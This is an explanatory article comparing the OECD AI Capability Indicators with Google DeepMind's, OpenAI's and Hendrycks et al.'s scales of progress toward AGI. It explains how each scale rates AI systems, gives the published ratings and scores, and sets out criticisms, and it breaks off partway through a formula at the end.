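# The OECD AI Capability Indicators compared with other scales of progress toward AGI

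## What are the OECD's capability scales, and where do they place AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across a broad range of tasks. Researchers disagree about which humans it must match and on which tasks, so two people can assess the same AI system and differ widely on how close AGI is. Most of the evidence they debate comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Much of it concerns large language models (LLMs), the models behind products such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce language by training on large amounts of text.

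Benchmark scores are hard for non-specialists to interpret. *From PISA to AI*, a 2025 post by staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which scored 0.893 on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. An education minister cannot tell from that figure whether the model could teach a class. ChatGPT also outperforms most students on PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, but that result does not show whether AI could keep a rowdy classroom in order or lay a roof tile.

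AI is also strong in some abilities and weak in others, an uneven profile that many writers call "jagged". A model may answer expert questions in chemistry but be unable to pick up a cup, so anyone who wants a single overall rating has to decide how much weight to give physical skills.

Four schemes try to use evidence of this kind to judge how close AI is to human-level ability. The OECD AI Capability Indicators (2025) rate the state of the art on nine separate scales of five levels each. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) ranks AI from Level 0 (No AI) to Level 5 (Superhuman) by comparing its performance with percentiles of skilled adults. OpenAI reportedly adopted an internal scale of five stages in 2024: Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. "A Definition of AGI" (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gives a model a percentage score, summed over ten equally weighted cognitive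 domains. Levels on different scales are not equivalent, so an OECD level 3 does not correspond to an OpenAI Level 3.

### Who built the OECD scales, and from what evidence

The OECD's AI and Future of Skills project produced the indicators. According to *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the second chapter of the OECD's 2025 report, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years. Another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024, some judging the whole framework and others a single scale in their own field. The OECD released the indicators in June 2025 as a beta version and asked for criticism. A companion technical volume contains a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release.

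The OECD chose to rate abilities, whereas labour economists usually rate tasks. Work in a modern economy involves thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, most of which draw on several abilities at once, and a list that long would be too unwieldy to help policy makers. Human abilities are far fewer, and they change slowly, so the OECD expects a scale built on them to stay useful as new benchmarks replace old ones.

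The nine abilities are language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking (judging one's own reasoning and knowing what one does not know); knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation (handling objects); and robotic intelligence (acting independently in physical surroundings). On each scale, OECD level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, such as the retrieval done by Google Search, and OECD level 5 describes AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between differ in kind, so a system does not move up by doing the same thing faster or with fewer errors.

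Ideally, a formal test that both people and machines can take would support every level. Many abilities have no such test, so the experts used their judgement, to a degree that varies widely between scales. For language, they could draw on thousands of tests. For vision, they sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and placed half of them at OECD level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also rated 32 component skills of vision, using the literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT 4o. The manipulation scale is based on 11 benchmark tasks, and the expert who developed it found no benchmark that properly covers the top two levels. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, so the experts worked from examples of what existing systems produce. For knowledge, learning and memory, the OECD relied mainly on the design of AI systems, considering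 what each kind could in principle store, retrieve and learn.

The nine ratings therefore differ in quality. The scales are weakest at their upper levels, because tests are scarcest there, and those levels matter most to anyone interested in AGI.

### One scale, level by level

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale, which shows well what the OECD means by a difference in kind.

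At OECD level 1, a system works in "structured domains", where it solves problems that people have expressed as equations, logical constraints or a simulation. Examples include scheduling and diagnosing a straightforward illness from test results.

A system at OECD level 2 combines quantities with qualitative reasoning, for instance about space and time, and can predict how a situation may develop through several states. The problem is still "described using conventional domain abstractions", meaning the technical vocabulary of its field.

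At OECD level 3, the system takes "problems described in everyday language" rather than in that vocabulary, and builds the formal model itself, as a student does with a word problem. This level also covers reasoning about what people think and intend, as long as the description states the social or ethical problem directly.

An OECD level 4 system follows what is happening in a complex social setting, identifies problems without being given them, and works out how to approach them. It handles everyday common-sense problems and some professional ones, in fields such as medicine, law and journalism, and it improves with experience.

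The OECD calls level 5 "aspirational". A system at this level handles messy problems that span several fields and affect one another, while forming long-term relationships with the people involved. The OECD's examples include detecting bullying.

Higher levels on this scale mostly require a system to do more of the work of finding and framing the problem, and the difficulty of the calculation matters little. A system could solve harder and harder equations without moving up a level if someone else kept writing the equations. A low OECD level is therefore compatible with superhuman performance in a narrow domain. The systems that earned AI its level 2 for problem solving are symbolic programs (planners, logic solvers and tools that check hardware or software designs for faults), which follow explicit rules and outperform every human at jobs like logistics planning.

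The OECD rated LLMs lower, placing them nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could reliably handle. They could accept problems stated in ordinary language, which is a level 3 skill, but the experts found them brittle and prone to hallucination (stating false information as fact).

### The ratings for November 2024

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the first chapter of the 2025 report, gives AI one rating on each of the nine scales. The ratings describe AI as of November 2024, when GPT-4o was among the most advanced LLMs.

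| Ability | OECD level | Systems behind the rating | What the next level would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o | Grasp of context, many more languages, continuous learning |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Reading body language and inferring intentions |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and solvers | Reliable work on problems in everyday language |
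| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Refining work to suit its context, as ordinary people do |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced LLMs | Evaluating its own knowledge; absorbing unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs and other generative AI | Learning step by step from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Leading computer-vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects; learning from feedback |
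| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories | Working amid moderate clutter and movement |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Multi-step tasks and dependable work with people |

Each rating in the table belongs to the best kind of system for that ability, and no single system has the whole profile. Creativity is the clearest example. AI reaches OECD level 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, a Google program that cannot hold a conversation but taught itself chess and similar games by playing against itself, and found strategies that surprised experts. The OECD judged that LLMs were typically at level 2 for creativity because they recombine what people have already written.

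An LLM on its own would therefore have had a more uneven profile than the table suggests. It would keep the 3s for language and for knowledge, learning and memory, but drop to 2 on creativity and to about 1 on problem solving, and it would have no manipulation ability. The OECD acknowledges part of this when it warns that capabilities that work in narrow applications may be hard to combine in one general system. The table rates what AI systems can do collectively, while claims about AGI are usually about what a single system can do.

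### Weaknesses the OECD admits

Every rating is a 2 or a 3, partly because of how the group built the scales. They set out the major steps from the past to a hypothetical future in which AI reproduces the whole human ability, then put the steps AI had already taken on the lower levels and the remaining ones on the upper levels. This made a middle rating almost inevitable for AI as it was in 2024. The OECD calls the pattern "an indirect consequence of our approach".

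OECD level 3 therefore does not mean three fifths of the way to human ability, and the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. This objection applies less to the written descriptions than to the numbers. For example, someone can check the claim that vision systems could not improve from their own feedback in 2024. Later movement between levels would also be informative, because the descriptions are now published and a system either meets them or does not.

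Another weakness is that, as the OECD concedes, some scales compare AI with average human performance and others with experts. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches "world‑class human creators". On manipulation, level 5 means the dexterity of a skilled human, and on vision it means human vision, which most people have. A 5 on one OECD scale can therefore mean something very different from a 5 on another. The choice of reference group affects all four schemes.

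The two chapters also differ on what a system must do to earn a level. Chapter 1 requires it to possess "most aspects" of the capability consistently and reliably, while Chapter 2 says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" up to that level. LLMs barely reached level 3 for language under the "most" rule, although they lacked sound analytical reasoning and tended to hallucinate. They would presumably have stayed at level 2 under the "all" rule. The difference is greater at the top of a scale, where the first rule requires most aspects of human ability and the second requires all of them.

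Smaller inconsistencies suggest that separate teams wrote the scales and nobody fully reconciled them. The knowledge scale places the fix for hallucination at OECD level 5, but the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of one's own knowledge, which should help with the same fault, at level 3. The first chapter puts the most advanced LLMs at level 2 for metacognition, while the third puts the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3". The OECD accepts that the treatment of hallucination may need harmonising and expects many researchers to dispute its ratings. This is reasonable for a beta version, but it means that a difference of one level between two scales is weak evidence of anything.

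### Level 5 as a benchmark for AGI

The OECD publishes no total or average across the nine scales. It suggests level 5 on every scale as a "possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence". Policy makers can examine this benchmark ability by ability, which the OECD thinks is harder to do with Google DeepMind's more abstract definition. A system that reached level 5 in language but not in manipulating objects would not meet the benchmark.

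The proposed benchmark for AGI is stricter in one respect than the definition it is supposed to serve. The same chapter describes AGI as AI that matches the full range of human "cognitive and social abilities", but the benchmark also covers physical abilities, since manipulation and robotic intelligence are two of the nine scales. The benchmark may be too lenient in another respect, because its wording requires level 5 performance on all scales but not from a single system. Nine specialist machines might therefore meet it between them. The robotic intelligence scale partly guards against this, since it covers the coordination of perception, movement, language and problem solving in a single agent.

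In a later OECD working paper's scenarios for 2030, the two physical abilities score below most of the others if AI progress slows or continues at its recent pace. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026), which does not represent the OECD's official views, describes four scenarios and gives each a hypothetical score on every scale. If progress stalls, the 2030 ratings are the same as those in the table above. If it slows, language rises to level 4, the physical abilities stay at 2 and the other six abilities are at 3. If it continues at its recent pace, six abilities reach 4, while social interaction and the physical abilities reach 3.

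In the fourth scenario, "Progress Accelerates", seven abilities reach OECD level 5, while manipulation and robotic intelligence reach level 4. AI systems can then do almost any professional task that people do on a computer, over any length of time, and they learn on the job. Hobbs and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a variant in which robots have caught up and all nine abilities reach level 5. They present this as only one version of the idea, and note that leading developers define AGI as matching or exceeding humans at most economically valuable work. Many people would say AGI had arrived well before all nine abilities reached level 5.

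The scenarios have no probabilities attached. Most of the experts interviewed for them expected, with low confidence, that progress by 2030 would fall between the slower and continued progress scenarios. Some also thought the accelerated scenario plausible.

The paper's scenarios start from a baseline that was out of date when the paper came out. Its tables count the change "from 2025", but the starting values are the ratings of November 2024. The analysis uses information up to October 2025, and Hobbs and colleagues report large gains during that year. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and on a test built from the work of 44 occupations, expert graders found the best system's output as good as or better than a human's 47.6% of the time. The ratings nevertheless stayed the same. One defence is that new ratings need a new round of expert review,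 and Hobbs and colleagues say AI still lagged in continual learning and in physical tasks.

### Two years without new ratings

The OECD had planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. It was to cover the early "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. It was also to cover the agents of 2025, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

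No such update seems to have appeared. In April 2026, the OECD conference session *AI’s Implications for work* (2026) introduced a database that links the indicators to occupations, but it did not mention revised levels. The project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presents a new measure of how exposed jobs are to AI but announces no new edition. In September, Karamanli's (2026) report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, still described the indicators as "currently published in beta form". The published ratings are two years old and describe the generation of GPT-4o, not AI at the end of 2026.

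The OECD has started to build on the scales. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper of May 2026, compares what an occupation requires on each of the nine scales with what AI can do, and calls the difference the AI Capability Gap. The measure covers roughly 900 occupations, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* Office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Jobs that depend on judgement, social interaction or irregular physical work have larger gaps. The OECD does not offer the measure as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and how quickly firms adopt the technology.

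The paper's abstract refers to "current AI capabilities" without dating them. The index probably uses the November 2024 ratings, since they are the only set the OECD is known to have published. If so, the gaps are too wide for abilities in which AI has since improved, and the error is largest for the occupations that rely most on those abilities.

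## How do the Google DeepMind and OpenAI ladders rank AI systems?

The Google DeepMind and OpenAI ladders can place a whole AI system at a single rank, whereas the OECD rates nine abilities separately. Both companies build the kind of system being assessed.

### Google DeepMind's grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) first released *Position: Levels of AGI* in November 2023 and published it as a conference paper the following year. They examined nine existing definitions of AGI and found that some considered only the range of things a system can do. For example, two researchers had argued that the chatbots of mid-2023 were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics in several languages. Morris and colleagues replied that a system that can write code but often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough to count as AGI.

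Google DeepMind's grid has two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Systems are rated as either narrow, for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

| DeepMind Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
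|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
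| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero | None yet |

From DeepMind Level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for instance, an examiner would compare the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. To rate as Competent at translation, a system would have to match a median translator, which is much harder than matching the average person, who may not know the second language.

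DeepMind Level 1 uses a different standard, the unskilled human, and covers a wide range of performance. For contract drafting, it includes both a system that is a little better than a layperson and one that is nearly as good as the median lawyer.

Morris and colleagues did not always apply their own standard. They placed the image generator Dall-E 2 at DeepMind Level 3 because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Most people draw badly, so this is weak evidence that Dall-E 2 outperformed 90% of skilled illustrators, as Level 3 requires. They do say that they placed the examples only approximately.

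A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading LLMs to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they ranked these models at DeepMind Level 1 overall, or "Emerging AGI". Under this rule, a model could outperform every living mathematician and still be at DeepMind Level 1 if it fell short of the median skilled adult in most other kinds of work.

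### What a general system must be able to do

The grid follows six principles that Morris and colleagues think any definition of AGI should meet. One is to judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so a system can qualify without being conscious or thinking as people do.

Another principle is that AGI does not require physical ability. Morris and colleagues accept that physical skills make a system more general, and that a system may need a body to learn some things about the world, but a system without a body can still reach every level. The OECD's proposed benchmark for AGI, by contrast, includes two physical scales.

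Morris and colleagues do insist on metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. Nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use, so a general system has to be able to learn skills it lacks. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the "most tasks" rule, because a system might master thousands of tasks and still be unable to learn another. They call learning a prerequisite for generality but leave open whether a test should make metacognitive tasks compulsory.

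A system can qualify for a DeepMind level through a demonstration, even if nobody deploys it. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues match that definition to DeepMind Level 4, and they think Level 2 best fits many other definitions of AGI.

Morris and colleagues use a second scale to measure how much freedom people give a system. It runs from Autonomy Level 0, where a human does everything, to Autonomy Level 5, a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people may still choose a lower one.

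The division into narrow and general is crude. For example, a coding agent that also handles email and spreadsheets fits neither column well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the division in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality for AI agents, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks for agents.

### Ratings since 2023

Morris and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025. They renamed DeepMind Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but did not change the ratings. The table still lists 2023 chatbots at DeepMind Level 1 and nothing at Competent AGI, and the text still dates its assessment to September 2023. The revision is therefore poor evidence about 2025 models.

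*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, is a better guide, and two of the original eight authors, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, worked on it. It equates AGI with Competent AGI (DeepMind Level 2) and describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". The paper dates from June, but its current text cites later results, such as OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Genewein and colleagues evidently did not think AI's mathematical results this year were enough for Level 2.

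However, they give no task-by-task evidence for this view. They also describe the Competent level as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, leaving out the word "skilled". That makes the level much easier to reach, since the median person cannot program or read an X-ray.

The writer Benjamin Todd reached the same verdict in *Do we already have AGI?* in early 2026. He rated models as expert at coding tasks that take several hours, but worse than nearly everyone at running a project that lasts longer than about two days. The models also often failed at simple web navigation, coped badly with people trying to scam them, and could not learn from more than about a week of experience.

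Part of that list is out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But such research is a small part of cognitive work, so this ability does not show whether any model is now Competent across most tasks.

Legg has used a simpler scale in public, running from "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, through "full AGI", which can also achieve feats such as developing new scientific theories, to superintelligence. He gave a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

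### Can anyone measure a DeepMind Level?

The OECD objects that existing definitions of superhuman AGI describe human abilities in ways that are "abstract and difficult to measure in practice". Its only example is the top level of DeepMind's grid, a system that outperforms 100% of humans. The OECD describes this system as doing so "across all tasks", but Morris and colleagues require only a wide range of tasks. DeepMind's Level 2 would have been a fairer comparison, because the OECD offers its own level 5 as a benchmark for human-level ability. Percentiles are also not especially abstract, since schools use them to rank pupils.

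The objection still has force because applying the grid requires someone to choose the tasks, find skilled adults for each one and test them alongside the system. Morris and colleagues did none of this. They say a benchmark is still needed but leave open which tasks it should include and what share of them a system must pass.

"Levels of AGI" is not quite consistent about the pass mark. It says a system could pass by succeeding on "the majority" of a future benchmark, but also that the required share is expected to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%. A model that reached the Competent threshold on 60% of tasks would be at DeepMind Level 2 if a majority is enough, but only at Level 1 if the pass mark is 90%.

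In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included Morris, Legg and Dafoe conceded much of the OECD's point, writing that there is "no clear framework" for measuring progress toward AGI. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), proposes a framework that divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. An evaluator would give a system and a large sample of people the same range of unpublished tasks in each faculty, under the same conditions. The system's score for a faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms.

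This produces a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median in even one faculty as a significant weakness, whereas under the "most tasks" rule, strength in other areas can hide it.

Burnell and colleagues also want a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they are skilled at the task. If a task requires special training, beating that group's median is easier than reaching DeepMind Level 2.

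*Measuring progress toward AGI* rates no real system, and the three profiles it shows are hypothetical. Good tests are scarce for several of the faculties, so Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the contest, scheduled for March and April, in a blog post with the same title as the paper. The paper also does not settle which tools a system may use during a test. For example, if a model can search the internet, its answers to history questions reveal little about its memory.

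### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its ladder to employees at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and it became public through press reports, including Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* that week. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that defines each stage in one line, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists those definitions.

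| OpenAI Level | Definition in the document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people |
| 2, Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem solving on a par with a person who has a doctorate but no tools |
| 3, Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days acting for a user |
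| 4, Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5, Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

A system can meet one wording of a level but not the other. A program that books a restaurant table takes actions, but it may not be reliable enough to work on someone's behalf for several days. Software that checks an inventor's calculations aids in invention without inventing anything. A claim that AI has reached OpenAI Level 3 or 4 is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says which wording applies.

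An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had shared the levels with employees, and that executives had told them OpenAI believed it was at OpenAI Level 1 and close to Level 2. Bloomberg does not say who supplied its descriptions of the higher stages. An unnamed person familiar with the meeting said leaders had demonstrated a research project with GPT-4 that OpenAI thought showed human-like reasoning. Asked about the demonstration, the spokesperson said only that OpenAI is always testing new capabilities.

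Senior leaders at OpenAI had drawn up the levels and considered them a work in progress. They planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board, and might change the levels.

### Where OpenAI has placed itself

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 18 September 2024, shortly after the release of the reasoning model o1, that o1 was taking the company from OpenAI Level 1 to the beginning of OpenAI Level 2. He added that this "enables level three relatively quickly" (Axios, *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, 2024).

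By 2026 OpenAI was describing its progress in other terms. In September it announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

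OpenAI does not equate the intern with its Level 3 or the researcher with its Level 4, and its announcement never mentions the five levels. The match would be loose, because Bloomberg describes OpenAI Level 3 as a system that works for several days, whereas the intern does work that would take a person several days. The intern also needs supervision. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes in the six months before the announcement involved at least one human intervention.

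The case for OpenAI Level 4 is stronger, at least in mathematics. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems produced in a single batch. These results meet the document's wording and arguably Bloomberg's too. Someone could reasonably put OpenAI at Level 4 for mathematics and still doubt that its agents can be left to run a user's affairs for several days. The ladder, as reported, has no rule for rating a system whose abilities vary this much between tasks.

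On 3 September 2026, three days before the research announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The columnist Siegler quotes that answer in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman does not mention a level in either account.

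### Objections to OpenAI's ladder

Brockman's announcement illustrates a complaint that dates from the ladder's release. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the ladder does not include the term AGI. AGI might arrive at OpenAI Level 4, Level 5 or a later stage not on the list. Quartz assumed it would arrive at the top stage and reported that OpenAI was four steps away from human-level AI.

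Whether a system counted as AGI mattered financially in 2024, because OpenAI's licences to Microsoft excluded any system that OpenAI's board judged to be AGI. Goldman suspected that the vagueness was convenient for OpenAI. That motive has since weakened, as Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggers any contract provisions.

Another objection is that the ladder goes past human level. No individual can do the work of a whole organization, and Genewein and colleagues similarly describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. One possible reply is that many organizations are small and ordinary. Several copies of a moderately able agent might, in theory, run a corner shop together. OpenAI Level 5 would then require good coordination but not superhuman thinking. Bloomberg's report does not specify what size or kind of organization OpenAI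 had in mind.

This reply undermines the order of the stages. Running a shop requires neither a doctorate nor an invention, so a system might reach OpenAI Level 5 without first reaching Levels 2 and 4. The stages look more like five different uses of AI than five degrees of one ability.

The published accounts of OpenAI's ladder also mention no tests for any stage. Axios warned in 2024 that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI itself. The ladder was only an early draft, and Google DeepMind had no benchmark either. But with a Google DeepMind threshold such as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, a tester at least knows whom to recruit and what result to look for. OpenAI's newer research goals are easier to check because the company publishes how often its agents succeed at tasks of a given length, though it measures this itself.

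## How does "A Definition of AGI" arrive at a percentage?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies a set of tests and adds up the results, whereas neither company's ladder comes with tests. The paper came out in October 2025, and its 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs.

"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. A model's AGI score runs from 0% to 100%, and 100% counts as AGI. The score leaves out physical skills and economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat revenue as a sign of general intelligence, because the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

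### From human ability tests to ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues chose which abilities to count using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test data. The psychologists mainly used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who are good at one test are usually good at another, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability.

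The map has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom and a smaller set of broad abilities, such as reasoning, in the middle. A single general factor is at the top, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow CHC theory. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed it, is a co-author of the paper.

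Hendrycks and colleagues based ten domains on the broad abilities in CHC theory and gave each domain 10 points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits this approach with fixing its breadth in advance, so a model cannot pass by excelling in a few favourable domains. The credit extends only to the list of domains. CHC theory does not settle how to adapt each test to a machine or how many points to give it, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to make those choices later.

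### How a model earns points

Mathematics has five areas worth 2 points each: arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. In each, a model gets 1 point for rudimentary ability and another for proficiency. In arithmetic, rudimentary ability means doing calculations such as 15,267 divided by 721, and proficiency means solving word problems. The harder probability questions are at undergraduate level. In one, an airline has accepted 12 reservations for a plane with 10 seats. Seven passengers are certain to come, and the other five each have a 50% chance. The model must calculate the probability that the flight is overbooked (18.75%).

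Some of the pass marks come from existing benchmarks. A model can earn both arithmetic points by scoring more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, as long as it has not memorised the answers. GPT-4 scored 4 of the 10 mathematics points, with 2 for arithmetic, 1 each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus. GPT-5 scored all 10. Research-level mathematics earns no extra points, so the Navier–Stokes proof would not raise a model's score.

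Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Four of its points are for linking unrelated things, such as a face and a name. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three are for exact recall.

The tests require the model to recall information after a delay, in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. An examiner might give the model a new 3,000-word story and ask about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another test, a user tells the model to use the Oxford comma and checks, after a week's worth of experiences, whether it still does so without a reminder. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 on all three parts.

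The rule about tools mentions internet search but not the notes some chatbots save about their users between sessions. A strict examiner would switch that feature off too, while a lenient one might leave it on and award a few points.

Some points also depend on a single pass mark. All 4 points for avoiding hallucination require a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, so a model that cut its rate from 40% to 6% would still earn none of them.

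### The sums

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, adapting to hidden rules | 0 | 7 |
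| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall, avoiding hallucination | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
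| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4's total is 8 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 27. GPT-5's is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57.

The first version of "A Definition of AGI" gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. Its summary table listed 5 points for working memory, but the detailed scores add up to 4: 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining them. With 4 points instead of 5, the total is 57%, which Hendrycks and colleagues now show on the paper's website.

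A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. Of the 43 points GPT-5 still missed, 10 were for memory storage and 7 for speed. GPT-5 read, wrote and calculated quickly enough, but it was slow with images and sound, so it lost the speed points for tasks such as reacting to a picture.

### How search and long context hide a missing memory

A model that scores 0 for memory storage can still answer questions about an entire codebase if the code fits in its context window, the limited amount of text an LLM can take in at once. A user may therefore not notice that the model can't store what it reads. Hendrycks and colleagues call a workaround like this a "capability contortion". They treat a long context window as a form of working memory, and without long-term storage the model has to learn the same context again in every interaction. Long contexts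 also take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and do not scale to work that builds up over days or weeks.

A search tool hides two weaknesses in a model. The model looks up facts because it cannot reliably recall them from its training. It also keeps no lasting memory of private conversations or changing circumstances. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that retrieving documents from a database is no substitute for learning from them, and suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

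Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure underlying abilities, so they try to rule out tasks that a model can solve by compensating for a weak one, as a forgetful person does with a good notebook. That person can still do a job well, and an employer may not care how. They make an exception for current affairs, where the model may search.

Support of this kind can greatly change a result. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

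### Can strengths make up for failures?

The total is an average of ten equally weighted domain scores, so a model could reach 90% with no long-term memory, even though Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. They acknowledge that the total "could be misleading", since such a model would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the domain scores alongside it.

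Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes different arithmetic. He replaces the ordinary average with a generalized mean:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

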